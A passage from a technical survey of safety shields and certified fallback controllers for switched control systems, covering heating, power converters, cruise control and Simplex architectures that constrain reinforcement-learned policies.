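and the same equation with the indices exchanged for $T_2$. The first term is heat from the other room, the second is loss to the outside at 10 degrees, and the third is the heater at 35 degrees, with $j_1 = 1$ when it is on. The four modes are the four on-off combinations, the period is 5 seconds, and $R = [18, 22] \times [18, 22]$.

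Fribourg gives no computed controller for these values, but the equations are simple enough to solve exactly. One round of cutting gives four pieces, and a single mode is enough for each.

| Piece | Heaters | Temperatures after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Both rooms 18–20 | both on | 18.5–20.4 in both rooms |
| Room 1 at 18–20, room 2 at 20–22 | only room 1 on | 18.8–20.7 and 19.4–21.4 |
| Room 1 at 20–22, room 2 at 18–20 | only room 2 on | 19.4–21.4 and 18.8–20.7 |
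| Both rooms 20–22 | both off | 19.8–21.7 in both rooms |

An ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees would make the same choices. According to the same equations, a shield that applies the per-step rule to $R$ would accept all four modes in about 97% of the box. In the converter's earlier box, both modes were safe in only 29% of the states. Temperatures change slowly relative to the width of their box, so a policy can make many poor choices before the shield has to intervene.

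The heating example also has a good single-mode fallback, which turns on only the heater in room 1. The rooms then settle at 21.6 and 20.6 degrees, and both stay between 18 and 22 degrees from about 98% of the starting points in the box. Choosing the mode at each step would add only the remaining 2%, far less than it adds for the converter.

In *Compositional Synthesis of State-Dependent Switching Control*, Le Coënt, Fribourg and colleagues (2018) computed a controller for the same two rooms with $R = [18.5, 22]^2$ and a period of 5 minutes. They use the same coefficients, so their unit of time must be the minute and both versions have a period of 5 units. Their algorithm took 4.14 seconds to show that the heaters can also bring the rooms into $R$ within 300 minutes from any temperatures between −35 and 22 degrees. After that, the rooms return to $R$ at least every 20 minutes.

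This computation cut each box into at most four pieces. Girard's grid for a similar two-room model was far finer, because a precision of 0.25 degrees required a grid parameter of 0.0014.

### Nonlinear modes and Euler's method

When a mode is nonlinear, the image of a box can have curved sides, and there may be no formula for it. One remedy is to enclose the image in a new box after every step, but the extra space this adds can accumulate. If a system only rotates the state, wrapping the rotated box in an upright one at every small step enlarges it by a factor of about 535 in one full turn.

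*Control Synthesis of Nonlinear Sampled Switched Systems using Euler's Method* (Le Coënt, De Vuyst and colleagues, 2017) uses balls instead of boxes. Euler's method approximates the path from a point $\tilde x_0$ by a straight line, $\tilde x(t) = \tilde x_0 + t f_j(\tilde x_0)$, where $f_j$ gives the rate of change in mode $j$. The ball's centre follows this line, and its radius must be large enough for the ball to contain the true path from every state in the initial ball.

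The radius depends on the one-sided Lipschitz constant $\lambda_j$, a number that satisfies

$$\langle f_j(y) - f_j(x),\, y - x \rangle \le \lambda_j \lVert y - x \rVert^2$$

for all states $x$ and $y$ in the region of interest. It limits how fast two paths in the same mode can separate. An ordinary Lipschitz constant is never negative, but $\lambda_j$ is negative when the mode pulls all states together.

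Let $e$ be the distance between the true path and the straight line. The line keeps its initial direction while the true rate of change varies, which contributes an error of at most $C_j t$ to the rate at time $t$. Here $C_j$ is the ordinary Lipschitz constant times the greatest speed in $S$. For a contracting mode, this gives

$$\frac{d(e^2)}{dt} \le 2\lambda_j e^2 + 2 C_j t\, e \le \lambda_j e^2 + \frac{C_j^2 t^2}{|\lambda_j|}.$$

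Let $\mu = |\lambda_j|$ be the rate of contraction. Solving the inequality for an initial radius $\delta_0$ gives the error bound

$$\delta_j(t)^2 = e^{-\mu t}\,\delta_0^2 + \frac{C_j^2}{\mu^4}\Big[(\mu t - 1)^2 + 1 - 2e^{-\mu t}\Big].$$

The first term is the initial uncertainty, which shrinks. The second is the error of Euler's method, roughly $C_j^2 t^3 / (3\mu)$ for short times. The bound holds however the mode is chosen, including by a trained controller.

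A mode passes the one-step invariance test if the ball lies in $S$ at the start and end of the period and its radius is a convex function of time. The radius then never exceeds the linear interpolation between its initial and final values. Since the centre also moves in a straight line and $S$ is convex, the ball stays in $S$ for the whole period, so the test needs no extra margin for the time between sampling instants.

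For the two heated rooms, the bound is very sensitive to the step length. With both heaters off, $\lambda = -0.005$, and if $S$ extends one degree beyond $R$ on every side, $C$ is about 0.047. A ball of radius 0.5 degrees around $(20, 20)$ would grow to a radius of 4.3 degrees in a single step of 5 seconds, which is too large to be useful. The error term grows with the cube of the step length, so dividing the period into shorter Euler steps greatly reduces the final radius. It is 0.54 with 20 steps and just below 0.5 with 100 steps. With 100 steps, the ball's centre ends at $(19.75, 19.75)$, and the mode passes the test.

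Le Coënt and colleagues compared their method with DynIBEX, a tool that encloses the paths in boxes with a more accurate integration method.

| System | Euler's method | DynIBEX |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation of four rooms | 63 s | 249 s |
| Two water tanks | 58 s | 246 s |
| Helicopter | 539 s | 1,412 s |
| Polynomial system, two tasks | 29 s and 4,203 s | under 0.1 s and 329 s |
| Boost converter | failed | under 1 s |

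The times depend partly on the software, since the Euler program was a few hundred lines of interpreted code and DynIBEX is compiled. The failure on the converter comes instead from mode 2, where the one-sided Lipschitz constant is 0.142 and the corresponding formula enlarges the ball by at least 11% per period. Mode 1 shrinks the ball by at most 0.4% per period, so it would take about 30 periods of mode 1 to undo one period of mode 2.

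This growth comes from the units. Multiplying the voltage by five, as in the grid method, makes the constant negative in both modes, so Euler's method might succeed on a rescaled converter. Le Coënt and colleagues don't report trying this.

Le Coënt and Fribourg (2019), in *Guaranteed Control of Sampled Switched Systems using Semi-Lagrangian Schemes*, later combined the error bound with a finite grid to guarantee that the system stays in $S$ for a chosen duration. A shield that must work indefinitely needs a stronger guarantee, such as a return to $R$.

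### From seven variables to eleven

The number of pattern tests grows as $2^{nd} N^K$, where $N$ is the number of modes, because there can be $2^{nd}$ pieces and each may require a search through about $N^K$ patterns. For the converter, with two variables, two rounds of cutting, two modes and patterns of up to eleven steps, this is about 33,000 tests. In a building with one heater per room, each additional room also doubles the number of modes.

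The limit of seven variables that Fribourg reported in 2013 reflects this growth. *Recent trends in control synthesis for hybrid systems* (Fribourg, 2016) reports that methods of this kind could handle about 3 variables in 2004, 5 in 2010 and 11 in 2016.

Compositional synthesis made the step to eleven possible. The designer divides the system into two parts and computes a controller for each. The computation for part 1 treats the state of part 2 as a disturbance that can take any value in part 2's safety box, and the computation for part 2 treats part 1 the same way. Each proof relies on the other part staying in its box, but this isn't circular because the argument proceeds one period at a time. If both parts are in their boxes at one sampling instant, each controller keeps its own part there until the next.

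Le Coënt and colleagues tested this on a house with eleven rooms and underfloor heating, a case from the Danish company Seluxit. Eleven heaters give 2,048 on-off combinations. The heat source can supply only four heaters at once, so they allowed at most two to run in a group of five rooms and two in the other six, which leaves 16 modes for the first group and 22 for the second. With one round of cutting and patterns of up to four steps, the formula for the number of tests gives about 17 million for the two groups separately and 31 trillion for the whole house.

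The computation took about 20 hours. The resulting controller brings all rooms from any starting temperatures between 13.8 and 22 degrees to between 18 and 22 degrees within 900 minutes. After that, it keeps them between 17.5 and 22.5 degrees at every sampling instant. Le Coënt and colleagues report that every known method that treats the house as a whole ran out of computing resources. The proof assumes an outside temperature of 10 degrees. The controller also worked in simulations of a mild winter and a spring with changing temperatures, but the proof does not cover those conditions.

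Smaller systems benefit less consistently. For a nonlinear model of a four-room apartment with 16 ventilation modes, dividing the system cut the computation time from 29 minutes to 20 seconds. Fribourg reports that with Euler's method, dividing a version of the same apartment cut the time from 48 seconds to less than one. For the two-room apartment, however, the divided computation took 220 seconds instead of 4.14. It also guaranteed warming only from 12 degrees instead of −35, because each controller has to allow for every temperature the other room might have.

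Shields could be divided in the same way, with one for each group of rooms. Each shield would check the choice of its own group's policy without information about the other group's policy, as long as the other group stays in its box. This would address the problem of several AI controllers acting on the same telecommunication equipment, but only if the loops influence each other weakly. The method of Le Coënt and colleagues depends on this weak coupling and also requires both controllers to switch at the same instants.

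### Controlling a reduced model

Some systems have too many variables even for this approach. In *Guaranteed control of switched control systems using model order reduction*, Le Coënt, de Vuyst and colleagues (2015) put the practical limit for dividing the full state space at about 15 variables. They instead compute the controller on a smaller model built by balanced truncation, a standard technique that keeps the combinations of variables that the inputs strongly affect and that strongly affect the outputs. After two rounds of division, a 15-variable system has about a billion pieces, while a four-variable reduced model has 256.

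The reduced model's outputs differ from the real ones by at most a computable error $\varepsilon$. If the controller brings the reduced outputs back into a target box, the real outputs return to that box enlarged by $\varepsilon$ on every side. To keep the real outputs within a safety box at all sampling instants, the designer shrinks the box by $\varepsilon$ before the computation, as in the grid method.

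Le Coënt and colleagues describe two ways to run the controller. The offline version computes the whole sequence of patterns from the initial state, using only the reduced model. If a learned policy deviated from this sequence, the proof would no longer apply. The online version measures the real state after each pattern, translates it into the reduced variables and looks up the next pattern. It is a better basis for a shield, although it needs a second margin for the error in the translated state. Both versions protect only the chosen outputs, so the designer has to include every quantity that could become dangerous.

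The 2015 method assumes that the modes differ only in their inputs, which excludes the boost converter, where the switch also changes how current and voltage affect each other. *Balancing-based model reduction for output-constrained optimal control of switched linear systems* (2026) develops balanced truncation for systems with such changes. The same reduced model remains usable when the switching sequence or the constraints change, which would suit a learned policy whose choices are unknown in advance. However, the method handles output limits through a penalty in the cost function, which discourages violations but does not rule them out, so a shield would still need a proven error bound.

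### A multilevel converter on hardware

The pattern method has also controlled a physical circuit. A multilevel converter uses several levels of direct voltage to produce an alternating voltage, in the form of a staircase that approximates a smooth wave. The SATIE laboratory, which also built the three-cell converter, built a five-level prototype. Its controller must produce the staircase while keeping the voltages of three capacitors close to their intended values. If the voltages drift, the steps become uneven.

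Fribourg computed the switching patterns in advance and presents measured output and capacitor voltages as experimental confirmation of the design. The slides show only plots of these voltages, without error figures or a comparison with another controller. The prototype followed the computed patterns throughout, so the experiment did not test how the circuit behaves when a learned policy chooses some of the modes.

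## Shields computed by simulation for reinforcement-learned controllers

The methods for power converters and heating systems can produce lists of safe modes, but in the published experiments no learned policy chose from those lists. Researchers at Aalborg University added this step by computing the safe modes for each state and then using reinforcement learning to choose among them. Their early work relied on certified bounds. They later replaced the bounds with simulation, which is much faster and covers more kinds of systems but gives statistical evidence of safety instead of a proof.

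### Learning inside a certified strategy

In 2018, Kim Larsen, Adrien Le Coënt and colleagues combined the Euler bound with reinforcement learning. Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which the controlled car, Ego, follows another car, Front. Once per second, each car can set its acceleration to −2, 0 or 2 m/s², and speeds range from 20 m/s forwards to 10 m/s backwards. Front may drive in any way within these limits. Ego must stay at least 5 metres behind Front but should otherwise follow as closely as possible.

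Goorden, Larsen and colleagues explain the method in *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*. It uses Uppaal Tiga, a tool that solves games between a controller and its environment but needs whole numbers. The model therefore stores a whole-number lower and upper bound for each variable. In every period, Euler's method encloses the possible states in a ball, and the model rounds the resulting bounds outwards. If the game is safe for everything between the bounds, the real cars are safe too, including between sampling instants. Uppaal Tiga returns all safe modes for each state, and Uppaal Stratego then trains a policy that can choose only from these.

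Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, scored the learned policies by the distance to Front added up over time, where lower is better. The total was 42% higher with the Euler bound, which covers safety at every moment, than with a version that checks safety only at sampling instants (2,627 versus 1,855).

They also tested how the cost depends on the number of modes a policy can choose from. They stored the safe strategy as a decision tree and merged neighbouring leaves, keeping only the modes that were safe in both, so merging could remove safe choices but never add unsafe ones. They then trained a new policy that could choose only from the remaining modes.

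| Rounds of merging | Nodes in the learned policy's tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 1 | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| 2 | 1,267 | 4,240 |

When Ashok and colleagues also limited how finely the tree could divide the states, the cost after two rounds rose to about 14,000. All these policies are safe, so most of the difference probably comes from having fewer choices. But in a model of two heated rooms, a slightly more restricted strategy gave the best policy. They suspect that having fewer choices made learning faster.

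In the cruise control example, choosing the mode afresh at every step doesn't enlarge the safe region. As in the cliff example, a fallback that always brakes is enough, because braking keeps Ego as far from Front as possible. If both cars brake until they reach their top reversing speed, and Ego's speed $v_e$ is higher than Front's speed $v_f$, the gap shrinks by

$$\frac{(v_e+10)^2-(v_f+10)^2}{4}.$$

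With Ego at 10 m/s and Front standing still, this is 75 metres, so Ego needs a distance of 80 metres. Ashok and colleagues hand-wrote a controller with only 25 nodes that follows the fallback rule, using this kind of test and braking as the fallback. It accelerates if braking one second later would still keep the cars far enough apart. Otherwise it holds its speed if that passes the same test, and brakes if it doesn't.

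The certified method needs a lot of memory. Goorden and colleagues needed a server with 100 GB of memory to compute the cruise control strategy. For a stormwater pond, the Euler bounds grew so quickly that the computer could not store them. Goorden and colleagues suggest that the ball may be the cause, because it has the same radius in every variable. The ball makes the rain intensity uncertain even when there is no rain and the intensity is exactly zero.

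One method replaces the ball with separate bounds for each variable, calculated from exact solutions of the equations. For the pond, it worked over a five-hour period and took two minutes and 4.6 GB of memory. For a six-hour period, it ran out of memory on a computer with 200 GB. The method also requires that exact solutions exist and that higher starting values never lead to lower values later.

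### Replacing the proof with simulation

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, avoid these requirements by simulating the system. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Divide the state space into cells of equal width $\gamma$.
2. Place $n$ evenly spaced points per variable in each cell, which gives $n^k$ points for $k$ variables. For each mode, simulate one period from every point and record the cells where the simulations end.
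3. Run the fixed-point algorithm on the cells as a two-player game, in which the controller picks a mode and its opponent picks one of the cells recorded for that mode.
4. For each cell that remains, store every mode whose recorded cells all remain as well.

At run time, the shield looks up the current cell and accepts any mode stored there. If a mode's outcome is partly random, the designer can simulate the worst case or treat the random quantity as another variable to sample.

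The simulator only has to predict the next state, so the algorithm also works for nonlinear systems and for systems whose state can jump. Brorholt and colleagues use a bouncing ball as their main example. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The ball loses 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce. The player must keep the ball from coming to rest but should hit it as rarely as possible. A policy trained without a shield, with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest, used about 48 hits in 120 seconds and was still unsafe.

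### How simulation can miss a danger

The shield would be provably safe if step 2 found every cell that the system can reach, but simulating a finite number of points may miss some. For example, suppose the cells are unit squares, and a mode turns one of them by 45 degrees around its centre and moves it exactly onto a target cell. The corners of the turned square stick out into the target's four neighbours. With $n = 2$, the algorithm simulates only the corners, so it records the four neighbours and misses the target, where 83% of the states end up. If only the target is unsafe, the shield would allow this mode. With $n = 3$, the algorithm also simulates the centre and the midpoints of the sides, and it finds all five cells.

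Brorholt and colleagues checked the recorded transitions for the ball by simulating from 100 million random states. With three points per variable and cells no wider than 1, more than 99% of the next states lay in a recorded cell. However, even one missed transition can make an unsafe mode look safe.

They therefore tested each shield in a million runs with a policy that chose modes at random. They also built a certified shield with JuliaReach, a tool that encloses all possible next states of a cell.

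| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Simulation, $n=2$ | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Simulation, $n=4$ | 2 min 14 s | No violation found |
| 0.01 | Simulation, $n=4$ | 19 min | No violation found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Proven safe |

On the grid of 3.6 million cells, simulation was about 130 times faster than the certified computation that succeeded. The two shields largely agreed, though the certified one was slightly stricter. On the coarser grid, JuliaReach could not show that a safe strategy existed.

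Simulated shields benefit because their two errors act in opposite directions. A missed transition makes a mode look safer than it is, but the grid makes modes look more dangerous, because one bad state rules out a mode for the whole cell. Both effects appear in the boost converter with cells 0.05 wide. Two points per variable gave a shield with no observed violations, but with three or four points, the algorithm found more transitions and judged the starting state unsafe.

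Brorholt and colleagues' converter turns 10 volts into 15 and must stay within half a volt of that target. The finest grid had 7.0 million cells of width 0.01, and computing the shield with four points per variable took 1 hour and 19 minutes. They found no violations and report a 99% confidence interval of 99.9995% to 100% for the probability that a run is safe. For the ball, they report a lower limit of 99.9999%, but a million runs without a violation support only 99.9995%.

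These percentages are per run, and run length differs greatly between systems. Brorholt and colleagues measured cost over 120 microseconds for the converter and 120 seconds for the ball. If the safety tests used the same lengths, a million runs would cover almost four years of operation for the ball but only two minutes for the converter. Five unsafe runs per million would then mean about 150 violations per hour for the converter. A certified shield doesn't have this problem, because a proof that one period leads back into the set also covers every later period.

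The choice of test policy also affects which shield errors the tests find. Brorholt and colleagues used random choices because a trained policy may avoid danger and so rarely test the shield. But a trained policy may also return repeatedly to a high-reward state at the edge of the safe region. A random policy rarely visits that state, so random tests can easily miss a shield error there.

### Training inside the shield

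A designer can use the shield during training, so that the policy chooses only among safe modes, or add it after training. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches on five systems and found that policies trained with the shield performed better. For cruise control, they also tested several ways of choosing a replacement when a shield added after training blocks the policy's mode.

| Use of the shield | Cost | Interventions |
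|---|---|---|
| After training, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training, replacement that minimises interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training, replacement that minimises cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, the policy's preferred safe mode | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Training inside the shield cut the cost by 39%, while the best choice of replacement cut it by only 5%. The value a reinforcement learner assigns to a mode depends partly on the actions expected to follow. Without a shield, it may learn to drive very close to Front and rely on manoeuvres that a shield would later block. The shield then forces it to brake, which leads to situations its training did not cover. Training inside the shield lets the policy adapt to these limits. It also avoids spending training time on unsafe states, and for the ball it produced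 a simpler strategy in less time.

This suggests that the per-step rule helps a learned policy mainly through the modes it accepts, and less through which safe mode the shield substitutes when it intervenes. A designer who adds a shield to a finished policy may therefore gain little from a large controlled-invariant set if the policy never learned to use it.

Brorholt and colleagues trained policies without a shield, using penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. Higher penalties reduced the number of violations but did not guarantee safety. The policies with low penalties achieved the lowest costs, partly by violating the safety requirements.

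### Modes that the machine must hold

Some machines can't change mode at every step. In Brorholt and colleagues' oil pump example, the pump has to stay off for two seconds once it stops. It fills a tank from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random deviations. The volume of oil in the tank must stay between two limits, and a low volume reduces wear.

If the pump must stay off for a minimum time after stopping, the volume and the point in the consumption cycle no longer determine which modes are safe. The shield must also track whether the pump is running and, if not, how long it has been off. Suppose the controller makes a decision every half second and, after stopping the pump, must keep it off at the next three decisions. The model then needs five copies of each cell: one for the running pump, three for the remaining waiting times and one for a stopped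 pump that may restart.

Before allowing the pump to stop, the shield must account for the effects over the full two seconds. If the volume is low, it keeps the pump running, because the tank could run dry before the pump can restart. At the upper limit, the shield can delay stopping the pump until the last moment, since a running pump can stop at any decision. The pump model has the most variables of the five systems. With 1.1 million cells and four points per variable, its computation took 5 hours and 23 minutes, the longest of the simulation-based ones in the paper.

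The one-dimensional example, $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u$, shows how much freedom a holding time can remove. If the system has to hold each new push for $h$ periods, the shield can accept $u = 1$ only if

$$1.2^h x + \frac{1.2^h-1}{0.2} \le c,$$

where $c$ is 5 under the per-step rule and 2 under the fallback rule. The table gives the largest state in which each rule accepts this push.

| Holding time in periods | Fallback rule | Per-step rule |
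|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 1.94 |
| 3 | −0.95 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −1.62 | −0.18 |

Longer holding times don't change the sets $[-2, 2]$ and $[-5, 5]$, because at the edges the system can hold the modes that balance growth for as long as necessary. But they leave the policy fewer choices inside the sets. With a holding time of two periods, the fallback rule already rejects the strong push at $x = 0$, while the per-step rule still allows it up to $x = 1.94$. With four periods, both rules reject it at $x = 0$. A large set is therefore less useful to a policy when each choice commits the system for a long time.

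### Uppaal Coshy

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the algorithm into a tool. A designer describes the system in the modelling language of the Uppaal tools, states the safety condition, and specifies each variable's range and how many cells to divide it into. Uppaal Coshy then computes the shield, and Uppaal Stratego can train a policy inside it. The time between decisions can vary, whereas the 2023 method required it to be fixed.

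The designer may leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as a counter for costs. But leaving out a state variable may produce an invalid strategy, according to *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* in UPPAAL's documentation. For example, the designer must include the time since the oil pump stopped. The designer also decides how to treat states outside the given ranges. Counting them as safe makes the shield more permissive, but the shield then protects the system only if those states are harmless.

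Uppaal Coshy handles randomness less systematically than the 2023 method. It draws random outcomes from the model and repeats each simulation $m$ times, because detecting every source of randomness in a general model proved difficult. If an outcome has a probability of 5% and is dangerous from only one sample point, the tool would miss it 36% of the time with $m = 20$.

A fine grid also needs a lot of memory, which matters on the small computers built into machines. Neighbouring cells often allow the same modes, so Brorholt and colleagues wrote an algorithm called CAAP that merges them into larger boxes and stores the boxes as a decision tree. It merges cells only if their lists of safe modes are identical, so this tree, unlike Girard's tree for two heated rooms, allows exactly the same modes as the grid.

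| System | Cells | Boxes after merging | Time to compute the shield | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

In the random walk, a player must cover a certain distance before time runs out, using steps that are either fast and expensive or slow and cheap. The ball's shield shrank by a factor of about 480 and the converter's by about 240.

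Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe run in 10,000 trials per system. They report that the shields are at least 99.47% safe at 99% confidence, but 10,000 trials without a violation support a higher bound of 99.947%, which matches the figure they give elsewhere for the ball. These trials are still weaker evidence than the million runs from 2023. A policy trained inside the ball's shield needed an average of 34.6 hits per 120 seconds, compared with 48 for the unsafe policy from 2023.

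### Coordinates that fit the motion

Much of a grid's size comes from cells that don't match the way the system moves. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, illustrate this with a point that circles a round obstacle. The point never gets closer to the obstacle, so every state outside the obstacle is safe. But on a square grid with cells of width 1, the algorithm keeps removing cells because some of their states lead to cells it has already removed, until no cells are left. If the grid uses the angle and the distance from the centre, the point always stays in the same ring of cells, and the algorithm removes no cells outside the obstacle.

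To compute transitions in the new coordinates, the algorithm converts each sample point back to the original coordinates, simulates one period and converts the result to the new coordinates. The safety guarantee still holds if the algorithm finds all transitions. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues replaced the height $p$ with the energy $9.81p + v^2/2$, where $v$ is the speed. This energy changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. Uppaal Coshy then needed 1,300 cells instead of 1.43 million. The computation took 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced the result to 79 boxes.

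The designer has to find suitable coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues used knowledge of the system to find them in two of their three case studies, and for the third they developed a method that doesn't require such knowledge. Better coordinates can help a learned policy even if memory is not a concern, because the shield rules out fewer harmless modes when its cells match the system's motion.

### Unknown probabilities and continuous commands

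All these shields require a model that predicts the next state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies finite systems in which the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Its method estimates the probabilities while the policy learns and recomputes the shield every 1,000 training episodes. The shield accepts a mode if the estimated risk of an accident within a fixed number of steps is at most 5%. If no mode meets this limit, the shield accepts the safest mode and any that are nearly as safe.

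Safety can depend on how many steps ahead the shield simulates. In one test, the policy chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other offers a higher reward but can lead to an accident. When the shield simulated up to 75 steps ahead, the final policy took the risky road and had an accident in 40% of episodes. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no accidents. A controlled-invariant set does not have this limit, because from any state in the set the system can be kept inside it indefinitely.

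Not knowing the probabilities also made the shield more restrictive. In a test where the policy collects rewards close to a dangerous gravity well, a shield with the true probabilities allowed an average reward of 19.86, with accidents in 4.5% of episodes. The learned shield had a similar accident rate of about 4% but allowed a reward of only 8.27. Without a shield, the policy earned 30.35 and crashed in 99% of episodes.

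Brorholt and colleagues found that a cautious shield can prevent the policy from collecting the data needed to relax the shield. They therefore had the policy take a random action in 5% of training steps, even if the shield would block it. This makes the method unsuitable for machines that must not have a single accident during training. Each new shield also changed which actions the policy could use, and in three of the five test systems the policy's reward dropped for a while after an update.

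Other recent work covers commands that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. A shield can't store a list of every safe value for such a command, so it needs another way to find a replacement. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) learns controlled-invariant sets from data. When the policy proposes an unsafe command, the shield can apply the nearest safe one. If there are finitely many commands, it picks the safe command that the policy assigns the highest value. The shield switches to a newly computed set only if that set passes a certification test.

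*ProSh* (2025) instead trains a second neural network as a backup policy and another to estimate the risk of each command. The shield uses these estimates to combine the main policy's command with the backup's. Its safety bound depends on the error of the risk estimates, so the designer has to establish the accuracy of the learned fallback.

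## Systems with one verified fallback and ways to enlarge its safe region

Many machines already have a simple controller that engineers trust, such as an emergency brake or a switch that turns off a pump. If this controller is the shield's only fallback and its recoverable region is small, the designer can train the policy to work within that region or try to certify more states as recoverable.

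### Handing control back to a neural network

In early Simplex designs, a controller that proposed one dangerous command lost control of the system until an operator re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added rules for retraining a neural network while the fallback is in control and for returning control to the network.

They call an action unrecoverable if it would take the system out of the fallback's recoverable region within one time step. The decision module can test for this in three ways:

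- If the model is deterministic, it simulates the action for one step and checks where the system ends up.
- If the model includes uncertainty, it computes all the states the system could reach in one step.
- It can also shrink the region by the farthest the state can move in one step, and hand over control whenever the current state lies outside the smaller region. This needs no simulation, but it also blocks harmless actions near the edge.

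If the network regained control as soon as its proposal passed the test, it and the fallback might switch constantly. Phan and colleagues therefore return control only when a simulation shows no new handover for a chosen number of steps, or when the state is well inside the region. The choice of when to return control affects performance but not safety, as long as the network's first action after its return also passes the test.

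One of their test systems is a simulated rover that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². The fallback first brakes to a stop, so a state with speed $v$ is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least

$$0.2 + \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 1.6} + 0.01$$

metres away. The first term is the required clearance, the second is the braking distance, and the third allows for parts of an obstacle that lie between two distance sensors. At top speed, the limit is 0.41 metres. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another handover for at least four steps. To gain this much room, the fallback turns the stopped rover to a random safe heading and drives on.

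The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. In those runs, it was in control for an average of 156 steps, or 15.6 seconds, which is about as long as a whole run by the network alone.

### Retraining on refused actions

While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing actions that the rover does not carry out. The system simulates each proposal for one step and uses the result as training data. Unrecoverable proposals receive a large penalty, and all others receive the usual reward for performance. Phan and colleagues warn that if the network were trained on the fallback's actions instead, it might copy the fallback's poor performance.

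They tested the network without the fallback on the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining.

| Outcome | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Target reached | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Time ran out | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. The obstacles were in the same places throughout training and testing, so the results may be worse with a different layout.

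Their second main example is an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose below the safe limit of 4 mmol/L, and the controller can't remove insulin once the patient has received it, so the fallback turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. During retraining, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. After retraining, the network proposed no unrecoverable actions in the test runs.

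If more insulin always means lower glucose, turning off the pump is the best protection against low glucose. The recoverable region then equals the maximal controlled-invariant set for that requirement, so no other fallback could enlarge it. Turning off the pump does not protect against high glucose, which the recoverability test does not cover.

A third experiment, with an inverted pendulum, shows why the penalty matters. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training under a fallback. In one, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own action and a penalty, and the fallback then ended the run safely. They trained both kinds of network for a million steps and tested them without the fallback. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about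 15 steps on average, while the networks trained with penalties never proposed one in runs of 500 steps.

This is consistent with the finding of Brorholt and colleagues that policies do better when they train inside a shield, because their policies kept the shield after training and never needed to learn what would happen without it. Phan and colleagues also report that penalties raised the average reward at least 25-fold, but this is mostly because the test stopped each run at the first unrecoverable action. When the fallback replaced those actions instead, the reward per step differed only by a factor of about 1.2 for one learning algorithm and 2.2 for the other.

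Retraining adapts the network to the recoverable region but doesn't change the region. If a task requires the machine to operate outside that region, the designer has to certify more states.

### A switching condition from a barrier certificate

One approach certifies a larger region in advance and switches as late as possible. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes the region with a barrier certificate $h$. It works like the barrier function of Kamali and colleagues, but has the opposite sign and applies to a fixed controller. The certificate is negative in every unsafe state, and the fallback can recover from every state with $h(x) > 0$. The paper's optimisation method starts from a small region in which the fallback is stable and repeatedly expands it towards the safety limits. The method requires a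 system that polynomials can describe.

At run time, the decision module has to predict $h$ at the end of the next control period, which has length $\eta$. It uses a Taylor approximation, which extrapolates from the current value of $h$ and its first $n$ time derivatives under the proposed action $u$:

$$\hat h(x,u) = h(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h^{(i)}(x,u)}{i!}\,\eta^i.$$

Let $A$ be the set of states within the machine's operating limits. The error of the approximation is at most

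$$\lambda(u) = \sup_{x \in A} \frac{|h^{(n+1)}(x,u)|}{(n+1)!}\,\eta^{n+1},$$

provided that the state stays in $A$ for the whole period. To ensure this, Damare and colleagues shrink $A$ by the farthest each variable can move in one period under $u$, which gives a smaller set $A_r(u)$. The fallback takes over if

$$\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0 \quad \text{or} \quad x \notin A_r(u).$$

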